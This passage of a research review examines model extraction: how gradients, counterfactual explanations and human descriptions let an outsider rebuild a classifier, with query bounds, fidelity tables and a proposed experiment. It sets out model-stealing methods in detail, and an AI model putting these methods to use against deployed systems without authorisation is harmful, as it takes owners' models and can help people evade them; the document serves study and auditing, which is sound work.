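where Aᵢ holds the weights going into unit i and wᵢ is the weight coming out. When unit i is on, it adds wᵢAᵢ to the gradient, and when it is off it adds nothing. The gradient is therefore constant within any region where the same units are on.

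Take a network with two features and two hidden units:

f(x, y) = 5 max(0.6x + 0.8y, 0) − 2 max(x, 0).

Moving from left to right along the line y = 1, the gradient takes three values:

| Position on the line | Units that are on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| x below −1.33 | Neither | (0, 0) |
| x between −1.33 and 0 | First | (3, 4) |
| x above 0 | Both | (1, 4) |

The copier can find both jumps without seeing inside the network. The first jump, (3, 4), is the first unit's contribution, 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The second, (−2, 0), is the second unit's contribution.

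The algorithm searches for these jumps along a randomly chosen line. It compares the gradients at the two ends and the middle of a segment, keeps a half in which the gradient changes, and repeats until the segment is so short that it almost certainly contains only one jump. It then continues along the line to find the next one.

A unit can produce the same jump whichever side of the plane it is active on. For example, a unit that computes 5 max(−0.6x − 0.8y, 0) would also produce a jump of (3, 4), but by switching off. To determine which side each unit is active on, the algorithm queries the output at h chosen points and their mirror images through the origin, which gives 2h linear equations.

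With probability at least 1 − δ, the whole procedure finds a functionally equivalent copy in a number of queries that grows in proportion to

h log(h/δ).

The algorithm reports when it fails. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features, d, because each gradient already contains d numbers. A query that returns only the output gives one number, so copying the model without gradients takes at least on the order of d × h queries.

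The proof assumes that each weight vector Aᵢ has length 1, that no two are parallel, and that they are all linearly independent. The first two assumptions are harmless because one can rewrite a network to satisfy them. The third rules out networks with more hidden units than features. The formula also has no constant terms, so every unit must switch on or off at a plane through the origin. The proof doesn't cover most networks in use, which have several layers and constant terms.

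### How many queries gradients save

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained one copy to match the original's outputs and gradients, and compared it with a copy trained on outputs alone. The outputs were numerical predictions, so the comparison doesn't show how much gradients help when the alternative is class labels alone.

Gradients cut the number of queries about 1,000-fold for a one-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network, a standard design for images, 10 queries with gradients worked as well as 1,000 without. The reduction was also at least 100-fold when a network of the same design classified small colour photographs, though the copier needed 100 queries with gradients instead of 10. For two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, the reduction was about 10-fold.

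The copier didn't need realistic images either. With random noise as the queries, 10 gradients produced a digit classifier with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 outputs produced one with only 71%. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do to make their pictures clearer, offered almost no protection. But gradients helped very little in copying a VGG11 with a ResNet-18.

Counting queries makes gradients look more efficient than they are. A gradient for a digit image contains at least 784 numbers, one for each pixel, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840. A thousand lists of ten class probabilities contain 10,000, which is not much more. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, warns that explanation queries can differ greatly in how much computation they need and how much information they release. It recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries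 and stating what counts as a query.

Milli and colleagues also measured how often their copies gave the true label, rather than how often they agreed with the original (fidelity). If the original is right on 90% of images and the copy on 75%, they could agree on anywhere from 65% to 85%. This matters less for the small networks, because the original and the copy are both nearly always right and so must usually agree.

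### Why a copied boundary shifts

A bank is more likely to give applicants counterfactuals than gradients, but its classifier's decision boundary may not be flat. The obvious way to reconstruct the classifier is to train a copy with the counterfactuals added to the training data as ordinary examples of approval.

This puts the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the bank approves anyone with an income above 0.5. The copier knows of a refused applicant at 0.4, whose counterfactual is at 0.5. Many training methods leave a gap between the boundary and the nearest examples on each side, so the copy's boundary ends up near 0.45. The copy then approves applicants between 0.45 and 0.5, whom the bank would refuse.

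Counterfactuals for approved applicants would push the boundary back from the other side. Some earlier researchers got the same effect by asking for the counterfactual of each counterfactual. Neither method works if the bank explains only its refusals.

Dissanayake and Dutta's solution is to change how the copy learns from counterfactuals. Let p be the copy's probability of approval at a counterfactual. An ordinary example of approval carries a penalty of −ln p, which is still 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.51 at p = 0.6. Training therefore keeps raising p, which pushes the boundary further into the refused region. Their "clamping" loss, at its usual setting, is instead

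−½ ln(4p(1 − p)) if p is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The penalty is 0.09 at p = 0.3 and zero at 0.5 or above. The copy is therefore penalised for putting a counterfactual on the refused side, but moving it further into the approved side doesn't reduce the penalty. Refused applicants still push the boundary towards the counterfactuals, and the penalty stops it from moving past them.

They also tried training the copy to output 0.5 at every counterfactual, which did worse. Many real counterfactuals lie some way inside the approved region, so this rule moves the copy's boundary into that region.

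The next table shows average fidelity after 400 queries when the copy has the same architecture as the original network. The first dataset is about whether people earn over $50,000, the second is about whether defendants reoffend, and the other two are about credit.

| Data | Ordinary labels, realistic inputs | Clamping, realistic inputs | Ordinary labels, evenly spread inputs | Clamping, evenly spread inputs |
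|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Credit card default | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Home equity credit (HELOC) | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

If the original classifier's labels split evenly, 96% fidelity corresponds to a kappa of 0.92. The networks are small, with 30 hidden units, but their boundaries can still have many flat pieces.

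Clamping doesn't always do better than ordinary labels. With one generator that aims for realistic counterfactuals, clamping reached 78% on evenly spread inputs after 200 queries, while ordinary labels reached 85%. Those counterfactuals often lie deep inside the approved region, where clamping does little to constrain the boundary.

The available information can also matter more than the loss function. On the home equity data, clamping reached 90% fidelity with 100 queries when it had counterfactuals only for refusals. The method that uses counterfactuals of counterfactuals reached 97%, and clamping reached 98% when it had the same data.

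### What the theorems guarantee

Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the right-angle property holds for any smooth boundary. A ball growing around an input first touches the boundary at the closest counterfactual, where the ball and the boundary share a tangent plane. Each closest counterfactual therefore gives a flat approximation to the boundary nearby.

If the approved region is convex, meaning it has no dents, a copier can approximate it by the region that all these planes enclose. For a smooth boundary and evenly spread test inputs, the expected disagreement shrinks in proportion to

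n^(−2/(d − 1)),

where n is the number of counterfactuals and d the number of features. With three features, doubling the queries halves the disagreement. With 11, halving it takes 32 times as many. In the researchers' tests disagreement fell faster than this, but the formula shows why a curved boundary with many features can be expensive to copy.

A ReLU network's approved region can have dents, so they divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each one. One closest counterfactual per cell is then enough, and random queries find them all with probability at least

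1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ,

where k is the number of cells the boundary crosses. Each of these cells contains the closest counterfactuals of some share of all inputs, and v is the smallest such share. If k is 100 and v is 0.005, then 1,000 queries guarantee only a 33% chance of success, while 2,000 guarantee more than 99%. For a real network, nobody knows k or v, so the theorem can't tell a copier when to stop.

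The last result assumes that the copy and the original give the same probability at every counterfactual and that neither probability changes too abruptly. The counterfactuals don't have to be the closest ones. If each probability changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and every boundary point is within 0.05 of a counterfactual, the two probabilities differ by at most (2 + 2) × 0.05 = 0.2 along the boundary. This result motivates clamping, but it doesn't apply to decision trees, because their output jumps at each cut-off.

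Decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees, need a different method. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents one that rebuilds them from counterfactuals. It reaches perfect fidelity with far fewer queries than earlier methods and certifies that the copy is functionally equivalent to the original. But the copier has to know that the original is made of trees and be able to keep querying it.

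### Copying from a small, fixed set of examples

An outsider may have only a few labelled examples and no way to ask for more. A neural network trained on so few can overfit, matching them closely but doing badly on new ones. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes*, tried to avoid this by representing each class with a prototype, a cloud of points between the class's own examples and the counterfactuals. The copy gives a new input the label of the nearer prototype.

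The method measures the distance between two clouds by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on the lowest total cost of moving the points of one cloud onto the other. For each class it looks for the prototype with the lowest

(distance to the class's examples)² + 0.5 × (distance to the counterfactuals)².

If each cloud were a single point, the prototype would sit a third of the way from the class to the counterfactuals. Another term keeps the counterfactuals equally far from the two prototypes. The counterfactuals then count as weak examples of both classes instead of full examples of approval, which should reduce the shift.

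The 2025 paper reports 93% to 94% fidelity after 300 queries, compared with 87% to 90% for clamping. However, its 500-query results for ordinary labels match Dissanayake and Dutta's 400-query results in every digit, including the spreads. This match makes the paper's comparison with earlier methods hard to trust, because Dissanayake and Dutta's results came from copying neural networks, while the 2025 paper reports copying logistic regression models.

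In *RECAST*, Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further and ran new comparisons. Counterfactuals often overshoot the boundary, for instance because some features can't change. RECAST therefore sets their weight from the data, giving them more influence on the prototype of the class they are closer to. Suppose refused applicants cluster at an income of 0.2, approved ones at 0.8, and the counterfactuals at 0.6, and the true boundary is at 0.5. The formula puts the prototypes at about 0.27 and 0.71, so the copied boundary is at 0.49. With the weight fixed at 0.5 and no balancing term, it would be at 0.53.

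The following fidelities are for copies of neural networks, made from 100 examples of each class and 100 counterfactuals:

| Data | Ordinary labels | Clamping | RECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 80.1% | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 41.5% | 76.5% | 85.5% |
| Home equity credit | 42.7% | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| California house prices | 45.9% | 71.6% | 71.2% |

RECAST is usually ahead, but two of its scores are only about 70%, which is a kappa of roughly 0.4 if the labels split evenly. The counterfactuals helped on the income data, where removing them lowered RECAST's fidelity from 90.8% to 81.6%.

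The scores for the older methods are much lower than in the 2024 paper, where clamping reached about 96% on the reoffending data with 100 queries. Zhao and colleagues say this is partly because they did not let the copier know how the original model scales and encodes its features. That restriction is realistic, but with two labels, a copy that scores 41.5% would do better with all its answers reversed, so something more than a shortage of data must have gone wrong. *SoK* does not rank extraction methods across papers because experiments differ in several such ways at once.

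RECAST also has a limitation that follows from its formula. The squared distance from an input x to a prototype is the average of its squared distances to the prototype's points. Subtracting one prototype's squared distance from the other's cancels the squared terms in x and leaves

2x·(μ₀ − μ₁) + constant,

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the average positions of the two prototypes. This is a weighted sum of the features, so the copy always has a flat boundary, however bent the original's boundary is. A flat boundary is hard to overfit, which may explain why RECAST does well with few examples. It also helps to explain why a decision tree trained without any counterfactuals caught up at around 1,000 examples per class, since more data can't bend RECAST's boundary.

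### Copies that nobody can describe

These methods work even if people can't put the boundary into words. For the striped discs, for example, the description "more thick than tilted" leaves out the conversion factor between thickness and tilt. A copier who could measure both could calculate that factor from one disc and its closest counterfactual.

A model can be copied even when its decision boundary is hard to describe. Nobody can usefully describe in words where a ResNet-18 divides one kind of photograph from another, yet Milli and colleagues trained a network that classified 75% of the photographs correctly by querying the original. For the small credit networks, the researchers did measure fidelity, and the copies matched the originals on 96% to 99% of realistic inputs without anyone trying to describe the boundary.

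The copy may be no easier to understand than the original. A second ResNet-18, for example, is as hard to read as the first, unlike the decision trees and rule sets that researchers extract for people to read. Even with a perfect copy, its owner would still have to work out what the boundary means, although they could now query it as often as they liked.

A fair comparison of a description with a copy would give the describer and the algorithm the same queries and score both on the same new inputs. If the boundary is flat and the counterfactuals are exact, the description could at best match the copy. A person's knowledge could help more with 200 examples from an unfamiliar network, where the best copies sometimes score only 70%.

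### Secrecy and auditing

Milli and colleagues mention several reasons for developers to worry about such copies: the model has commercial value, people may game it once they know how it works, and it may leak information about its training data. They argue that a company offering standard gradient explanations would effectively give the model away. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) also treats extraction as a threat to the owner's intellectual property, and *Cutpurse* (2026) cites work in which feature-importance explanations make a model easier to copy and evade.

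A company can reveal less about its model by explaining only refusals, or by giving counterfactuals that lie well past the boundary. The second option would lead applicants to think they need to save more than they do. Milli and colleagues ask whether anyone can design useful explanations that make a model hard to reconstruct, and note that the trade-off is hard to study because there is no agreed measure of explanation quality.

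The same leak can help auditors. Zhao and colleagues present RECAST as a tool for groups that want to check a lending or hiring model for discrimination when its owner won't give them access. Dissanayake and Dutta add that applicants could pool their results to estimate their chances before applying, which is useful when each credit application lowers their credit score.

The auditors' case is reasonable, but a copy with a high fidelity score may still be too inaccurate for an audit. Suppose a bank approves 50% of men and 40% of women, and a copy matches its decisions for 91% of each group. The copy might approve anywhere from 41% to 59% of men and from 31% to 49% of women, so the bank's 10-point gap in favour of men could appear as a gap of 28 points in favour of men or 8 points in favour of women. If the auditor already has the bank's decisions for a representative sample, comparing approval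 rates directly is safer. The copy can then be used for questions that the sample can't answer, such as what would happen to a particular applicant with higher savings.

RECAST's copy stayed closer to the original model on fairness measures than the older methods' copies did. But its boundary is flat, so each feature has the same weight for everyone. If a bank required more savings from women than from men, but only at low incomes, the copy couldn't represent that rule, and an auditor who relied on it could miss the discrimination.

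## Using a human description to rebuild a classifier

Algorithms can rebuild a classifier from gradients or counterfactuals alone, but many systems return only a label, and learning a rule from labels can take many queries. A person's description of a classifier's rule could reduce that number by identifying the features that matter, its form and the inputs worth querying. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) tested attacks that copy image and language models and found that a few queries are enough only when the attacker already knows something about the inputs and can choose informative queries.

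### How many queries a description could save

Suppose a classifier takes 20 yes-or-no features, and its rule is a conjunction, meaning conditions joined by "and", such as "A and not B". Each feature can appear as it stands, appear negated or be absent, so n features allow 3ⁿ conjunctions, as Vempala (2023), in *PAC Learning*, explains. The copier queries random inputs and keeps any conjunction that agrees with all the labels. The number of queries m is large enough if

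m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε,

where |H| is the number of candidate rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy then disagrees with the model on at most a share ε of inputs. The true rule must be among the candidates, and the queries must come from the same distribution as the inputs used to score the copy.

Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison credit this bound to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues. The proof is short. A rule that is wrong on more than ε of inputs has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of agreeing with the labels of m random inputs, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with all m labels is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

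The table illustrates the logic with ε = δ = 0.05 and doesn't report an experiment. The bound gives a sufficient number of queries, so a copier may need fewer.

| What the copier assumes | Candidate rules | Random queries that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rule | 2^1,048,576 | 14.5 million |
| A conjunction of any of the 20 features | 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion | 500 |
| Any rule that uses only A, B and C | 256 | 171 |
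| A conjunction of A, B and C | 27 | 126 |

With no assumptions, the bound is useless because it exceeds the number of possible inputs, about a million. Knowing the form of the rule lowers the bound to 500, and a description that correctly names the three relevant features lowers it to 126. That description cuts the number of candidates from 3.5 billion to 27, but the bound falls much less because it depends on the logarithm of that number.

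In one theoretical setting, a learner labels each input and justifies the label by pointing to an earlier input. If the label is wrong, a teacher names a feature that distinguishes the two. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) explains that the limit on the learner's mistakes doesn't depend on the number of features, so irrelevant features don't raise it. But the original guarantee assumed that the teacher never errs. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) gives algorithms that tolerate some errors, and shows that an obvious way of handling them makes the guarantee worthless when the number of features is unlimited.

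### What an omission costs

Suppose the true rule is "A and B and C", but the description omits C. A copier who trusts the description considers only the nine conjunctions of A and B. The best of these is "A and B", which is wrong whenever A and B hold and C doesn't. If inputs are uniform, that happens for one input in eight, so the copy's error rate is at least 12.5%, however many queries the copier makes. No other rule that uses only A and B does better.

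The size of the floor depends on the inputs. If inputs with both A and B still make up a quarter of the total, but C holds for 90% of them, the floor is only 2.5%. The bound can't reveal this problem, because it applies only when the true rule is a candidate. But the copier would probably notice, since the first queried input with A and B but not C would contradict "A and B". With uniform inputs, 23 random queries have at least a 95% chance of including such an input.

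A cautious copier can allow from the start for the description having left out a feature. There are 9 × 37 = 333 conjunctions of A, B and at most one other feature, and these candidates now include the true rule. For them, 177 queries suffice, which is more than the 126 for a complete description but far fewer than 500.

The copier can do even better by choosing the queries. Once they find one input that the model labels yes, they can change its 20 features one at a time. A feature belongs to the conjunction exactly when changing it turns the label to no, so 20 further queries reveal the whole rule. The incomplete description "A and B" is still useful because half of the inputs that fit it are labelled yes. The copier therefore needs about two queries to find a yes input, and changing its features then reveals C.

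The description saves more queries when the classifier rarely answers yes. If the rule has three features, random guessing finds a yes after eight queries on average, so the description saves only about six. If the rule has ten features, random guessing takes about 1,000 queries, while a correct description leads to a yes immediately.

Slides from VUB, a university in Brussels, give the minimum as log₂|H| queries, rounded up, where |H| is the number of candidates and each query rules out half of those remaining. That is 32 queries for all 20 features and 5 for three. The first queries can't split conjunctions this evenly, because any input satisfies only (2/3)²⁰, or 0.03%, of the 3.5 billion candidates. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats copying a model as active learning, in which the learner chooses its queries and tries to use few of them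 because many services charge for each one.

### Recovering the rule behind a trained network

Trained networks rarely follow a short rule exactly, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to them. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set two public challenges to test whether people could still recover a rule. For each, he trained a small network on labels from a secret function he had written, and people had to find the function. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first challenge and, with a reservation, the second.

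The first network labels images of handwritten digits as 0 or 1. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn proposed that it compares each image with one particular picture of the digit 1, which Casper had published as a hint. Their score multiplies each pixel's brightness by the brightness of the matching pixel in the hint minus a half, then adds up the results. The label is 0 if

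−17,305 < score < −7,762,

and 1 otherwise. In words, the network outputs 1 for images that clearly resemble either the hint or its negative.

This rule matched the network's labels on 96.2% of images. The rule splits the images almost evenly between the two labels, so the kappa is about 0.92. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper revealed that his function measured the total difference in brightness between an image and the hint, and labeled an image 0 if the difference was medium. If the hint contained only pure black and white pixels, that difference would equal a constant minus twice the score, and the two rules would be the same. Even the true function wouldn't match the network perfectly, because the network gets only 95.6% of test images right.

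Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also checked whether the network works as they described. They claimed that 48 of the 200 neurons in one layer detect the hint, 31 detect its negative and 121 do nothing. They then replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on another image for which their account predicted a similar value. This left 93% to 94% of the labels unchanged. If they had assigned the neurons the wrong roles, the replacements would probably have changed many more labels.

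The hint was a partial description, since it showed which image mattered but not how. Casper reports that it allowed one person to find the labelling function by playing with the model, without examining its insides. The verbal version of the rule could also reduce the number of queries needed. It omits the two cut-offs, but someone who had it could sort the 60,000 images by score, find one labelled 0, and search for the cut-off on each side by repeatedly halving the range. That takes about 16 queries per cut-off if the network follows the rule exactly, and somewhat more if they have to check for exceptions.

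The second network was a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. It takes two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and outputs 0 or 1. Casper's function adds and subtracts points based on several comparisons between x and y, plus a term that varies irregularly as x increases. It outputs 1 if the total is zero or more.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't find this function. Their second post, also called *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, argues that nobody could feasibly recover it from the network, which had mostly memorised its training examples and filled in the gaps between them. They described the network as outputting 1 when two conditions hold. Each condition looks up one number for x and another for y, adds them, and compares the total with a threshold. This description matched the network on 91.5% of inputs. Applying two such thresholds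 to the network's internal values matched 97.4%, but someone rebuilding the classifier would have to run part of the network to get those values.

The description therefore works fairly well as a copy, but a person would struggle to put it into words. It needs four lists of 113 numbers, which is far fewer than the 12,769 outputs in a full table but far more than most people could remember. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" but criticised it for not explaining why the network's mistakes occur near the curved parts of the boundary.

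A later post, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, argues that the network does have a coherent method. For any fixed x, the labels change at most twice as y increases, and the post argues that the network learns a pattern for each x and roughly where the changes fall. Four of the 1,024 neurons in one layer are enough to match 98.7% of the network's outputs. The post also presents a transformer with hand-set weights that reproduces Casper's function exactly. This shows that a transformer can use the proposed method but, as the post acknowledges, not that the challenge network does. Casper's function was already public when the post was written, which made the pattern easier to find.

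These cases are only partly about rebuilding a black box, because the solvers could see every weight. Two fairly experienced researchers spent about 24 working hours on each network. They also tested their own formulas, so nobody had to rebuild the network from their words. Acelas automated the scoring in a follow-up contest (*Capture the Flag Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*). Entrants submit a labelling function or a set of weights, and a program compares it with held-out data, which tests the copy but not a description of the classifier.

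### Training classifiers on written explanations

Other researchers have used people's explanations to train new classifiers. In these studies, people explained their own labels or described a dataset rather than a black-box classifier, but the same methods could also work with descriptions of a classifier.

Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, asked people to label sentences and give a reason for each label. One task was to decide whether a news sentence implies that two people are married. A typical reason was that "her husband" appears within three words of the second name. A program turned each reason into possible rules and discarded any that contradicted the example or gave every sentence the same label. The researchers used the remaining rules to label thousands of other sentences, with some errors, and trained a logistic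 regression model on those labels.

The table compares 30 explanations with different numbers of plain labels, using F1 scores out of 100. Collecting 30 explanations took about as long as collecting 60 labels.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | 300 labels | 1,000 labels | 3,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 50.1 | 15.9 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 41.8 | 55.0 |
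| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 37.5 | 41.9 | 44.5 | – |
| Proteins affected by enzymes | 47.3 | 42.1 | 51.0 | 57.6 | – | – |

Explanations helped a great deal on the married-couples task but only modestly on the protein task, where 300 labels did better. The disease result is weaker evidence about ordinary explanations, because someone wrote the explanations for that task by translating existing computer rules into English. On every task, plain labels did better than explanations once there were enough of them. Each query to a black-box classifier returns a label, so explanations should help most when queries are limited or expensive.

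The explanations didn't have to be exact. For 57% of correctly interpreted explanations, Hancock and colleagues found a more accurate rule that differed in only one element. In one example, the explanation was that "husband" came right before the first name. Interpreted correctly, this rule was 13.6% accurate, but misreading "first" as "second" raised its accuracy to 66.2%. The final model also learned useful phrases that nobody had mentioned. People's reasons seem to be better as starting points than as finished rules, which fits the case for letting queries correct a description.

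*A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (2022) reports that explanations can stop a model from relying on accidental patterns in its data. This helps when the aim is to get the right answer, but not always when the aim is to copy a black box. If the black box relies on such a pattern, a faithful copy must too, and a person who explains how the task ought to be done will make the copy less faithful.

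*CLUES* (Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava, 2022) collected descriptions of whole datasets. Mechanical Turk workers acting as teachers each saw 15 or 16 labelled examples from one of its real-world tasks, such as telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, and wrote at least two sentences about how to classify them. Other workers, the students, then labelled new examples using only a teacher's sentences. Teachers scored 64% on new examples and students 55%. Most of the tasks had only two possible labels, so the students' score is not far above guessing.

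Some of that score may not come from the text. On a task about tic-tac-toe, students did about 13% better than their teachers, probably because they could work out the answers using common sense. A control without the text would have shown how often this happened.

Menon and colleagues also trained a language model to use the explanations. It predicts whether each sentence supports a label, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it, then averages the results. On unfamiliar real-world tasks, it was up to 18% more accurate, in relative terms, than models without this step. Simply adding the sentences to the input didn't help. In tests with artificial rules, the benefit disappeared when explanations contained words like "usually", which appeared in about half of the human explanations. The study used language models from before 2022, and newer ones may do better.

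In *ALICE*, Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) used an algorithm to pick pairs of classes, then asked an expert to explain how the classes in each pair differ. Models that used these explanations outperformed models trained on 40% to 100% more data. An explanation of what separates two classes partly describes the boundary between them, so the same procedure might help someone who wants to copy a black-box classifier but doesn't know which part of its boundary to ask about.

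### An experiment that would combine description and reconstruction

A limited search of preprints found no study that scores people's descriptions of a model and then rebuilds the model from them. One may exist elsewhere, especially in psychology. In the closest work, machines write the descriptions. *MaNtLE* (2023) trains a language model to explain a black-box classifier from examples of its inputs and outputs, and *UNBOX* (2026) searches for a text prompt whose generated images most strongly activate one class of an image classifier. Du and colleagues condense what a text classifier associates with each label into short descriptions. These were least precise for a vaguely defined label such as "jailbreak".

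The procedure used by Menon and colleagues could be adapted by replacing the dataset's labels with a model's outputs. The experiment might run as follows:

1. Train six classifiers on the same data: two decision sets, two logistic regression models and two small neural networks. Give the features meaningless names so that nobody can rely on prior knowledge.
2. Show each describer 50 inputs with one classifier's outputs. The describer writes a description, then predicts the outputs for new inputs, half of them near the boundary.
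3. Have two raters score each description separately for the features, the directions of their effects, the cut-offs and the way the conditions combine. Readers who have never seen the model also label inputs directly from the text.
4. Give each description to a builder, who turns it into a set of candidate rules before seeing any outputs. An algorithm then fits a copy using 0, 10, 30, 100 or 300 further queries.
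5. Measure each copy's fidelity and kappa on new inputs, both over the whole distribution and near the boundary.

The copies need the same kinds of controls as human readers. One algorithm should build a copy without a description, using the same 50 outputs and the same number of further queries. Another copy should use a description of a different classifier.

With these controls, a description can't add facts about the model, because the describer saw only what the algorithm has. Any improvement must come from the person's sense of which rules are plausible, or from a better choice of further queries. In a second version, describers could read the model's rules or an explanation of it, as the Stanford students did, so their descriptions could contain information that the 50 outputs don't.

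The builder should use each description twice, once as a strict limit on the candidate rules and once as a first guess that queries can overrule. The calculation with the missing C suggests that when a description is incomplete, strict copies will stop improving at some level of fidelity, while flexible copies will continue to improve.

The main analysis should compare people who described the same classifier. Across different classifiers, description scores and fidelity would probably correlate anyway, because simple models are easier both to describe and to copy. For example, Menon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between teachers' and students' accuracy when they compared task averages, but only 0.17 when they compared individuals after subtracting each task's average.

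If the correlation between description scores and fidelity is only 0.17, a study would need about 270 describers, or 45 for each classifier, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. If the correlation is 0.3, about 85 describers in total would be enough. Scoring the parts of each description separately would show which parts matter. For example, leaving out the cut-offs might make little difference after 30 queries, while leaving out a feature could still reduce fidelity after 300.
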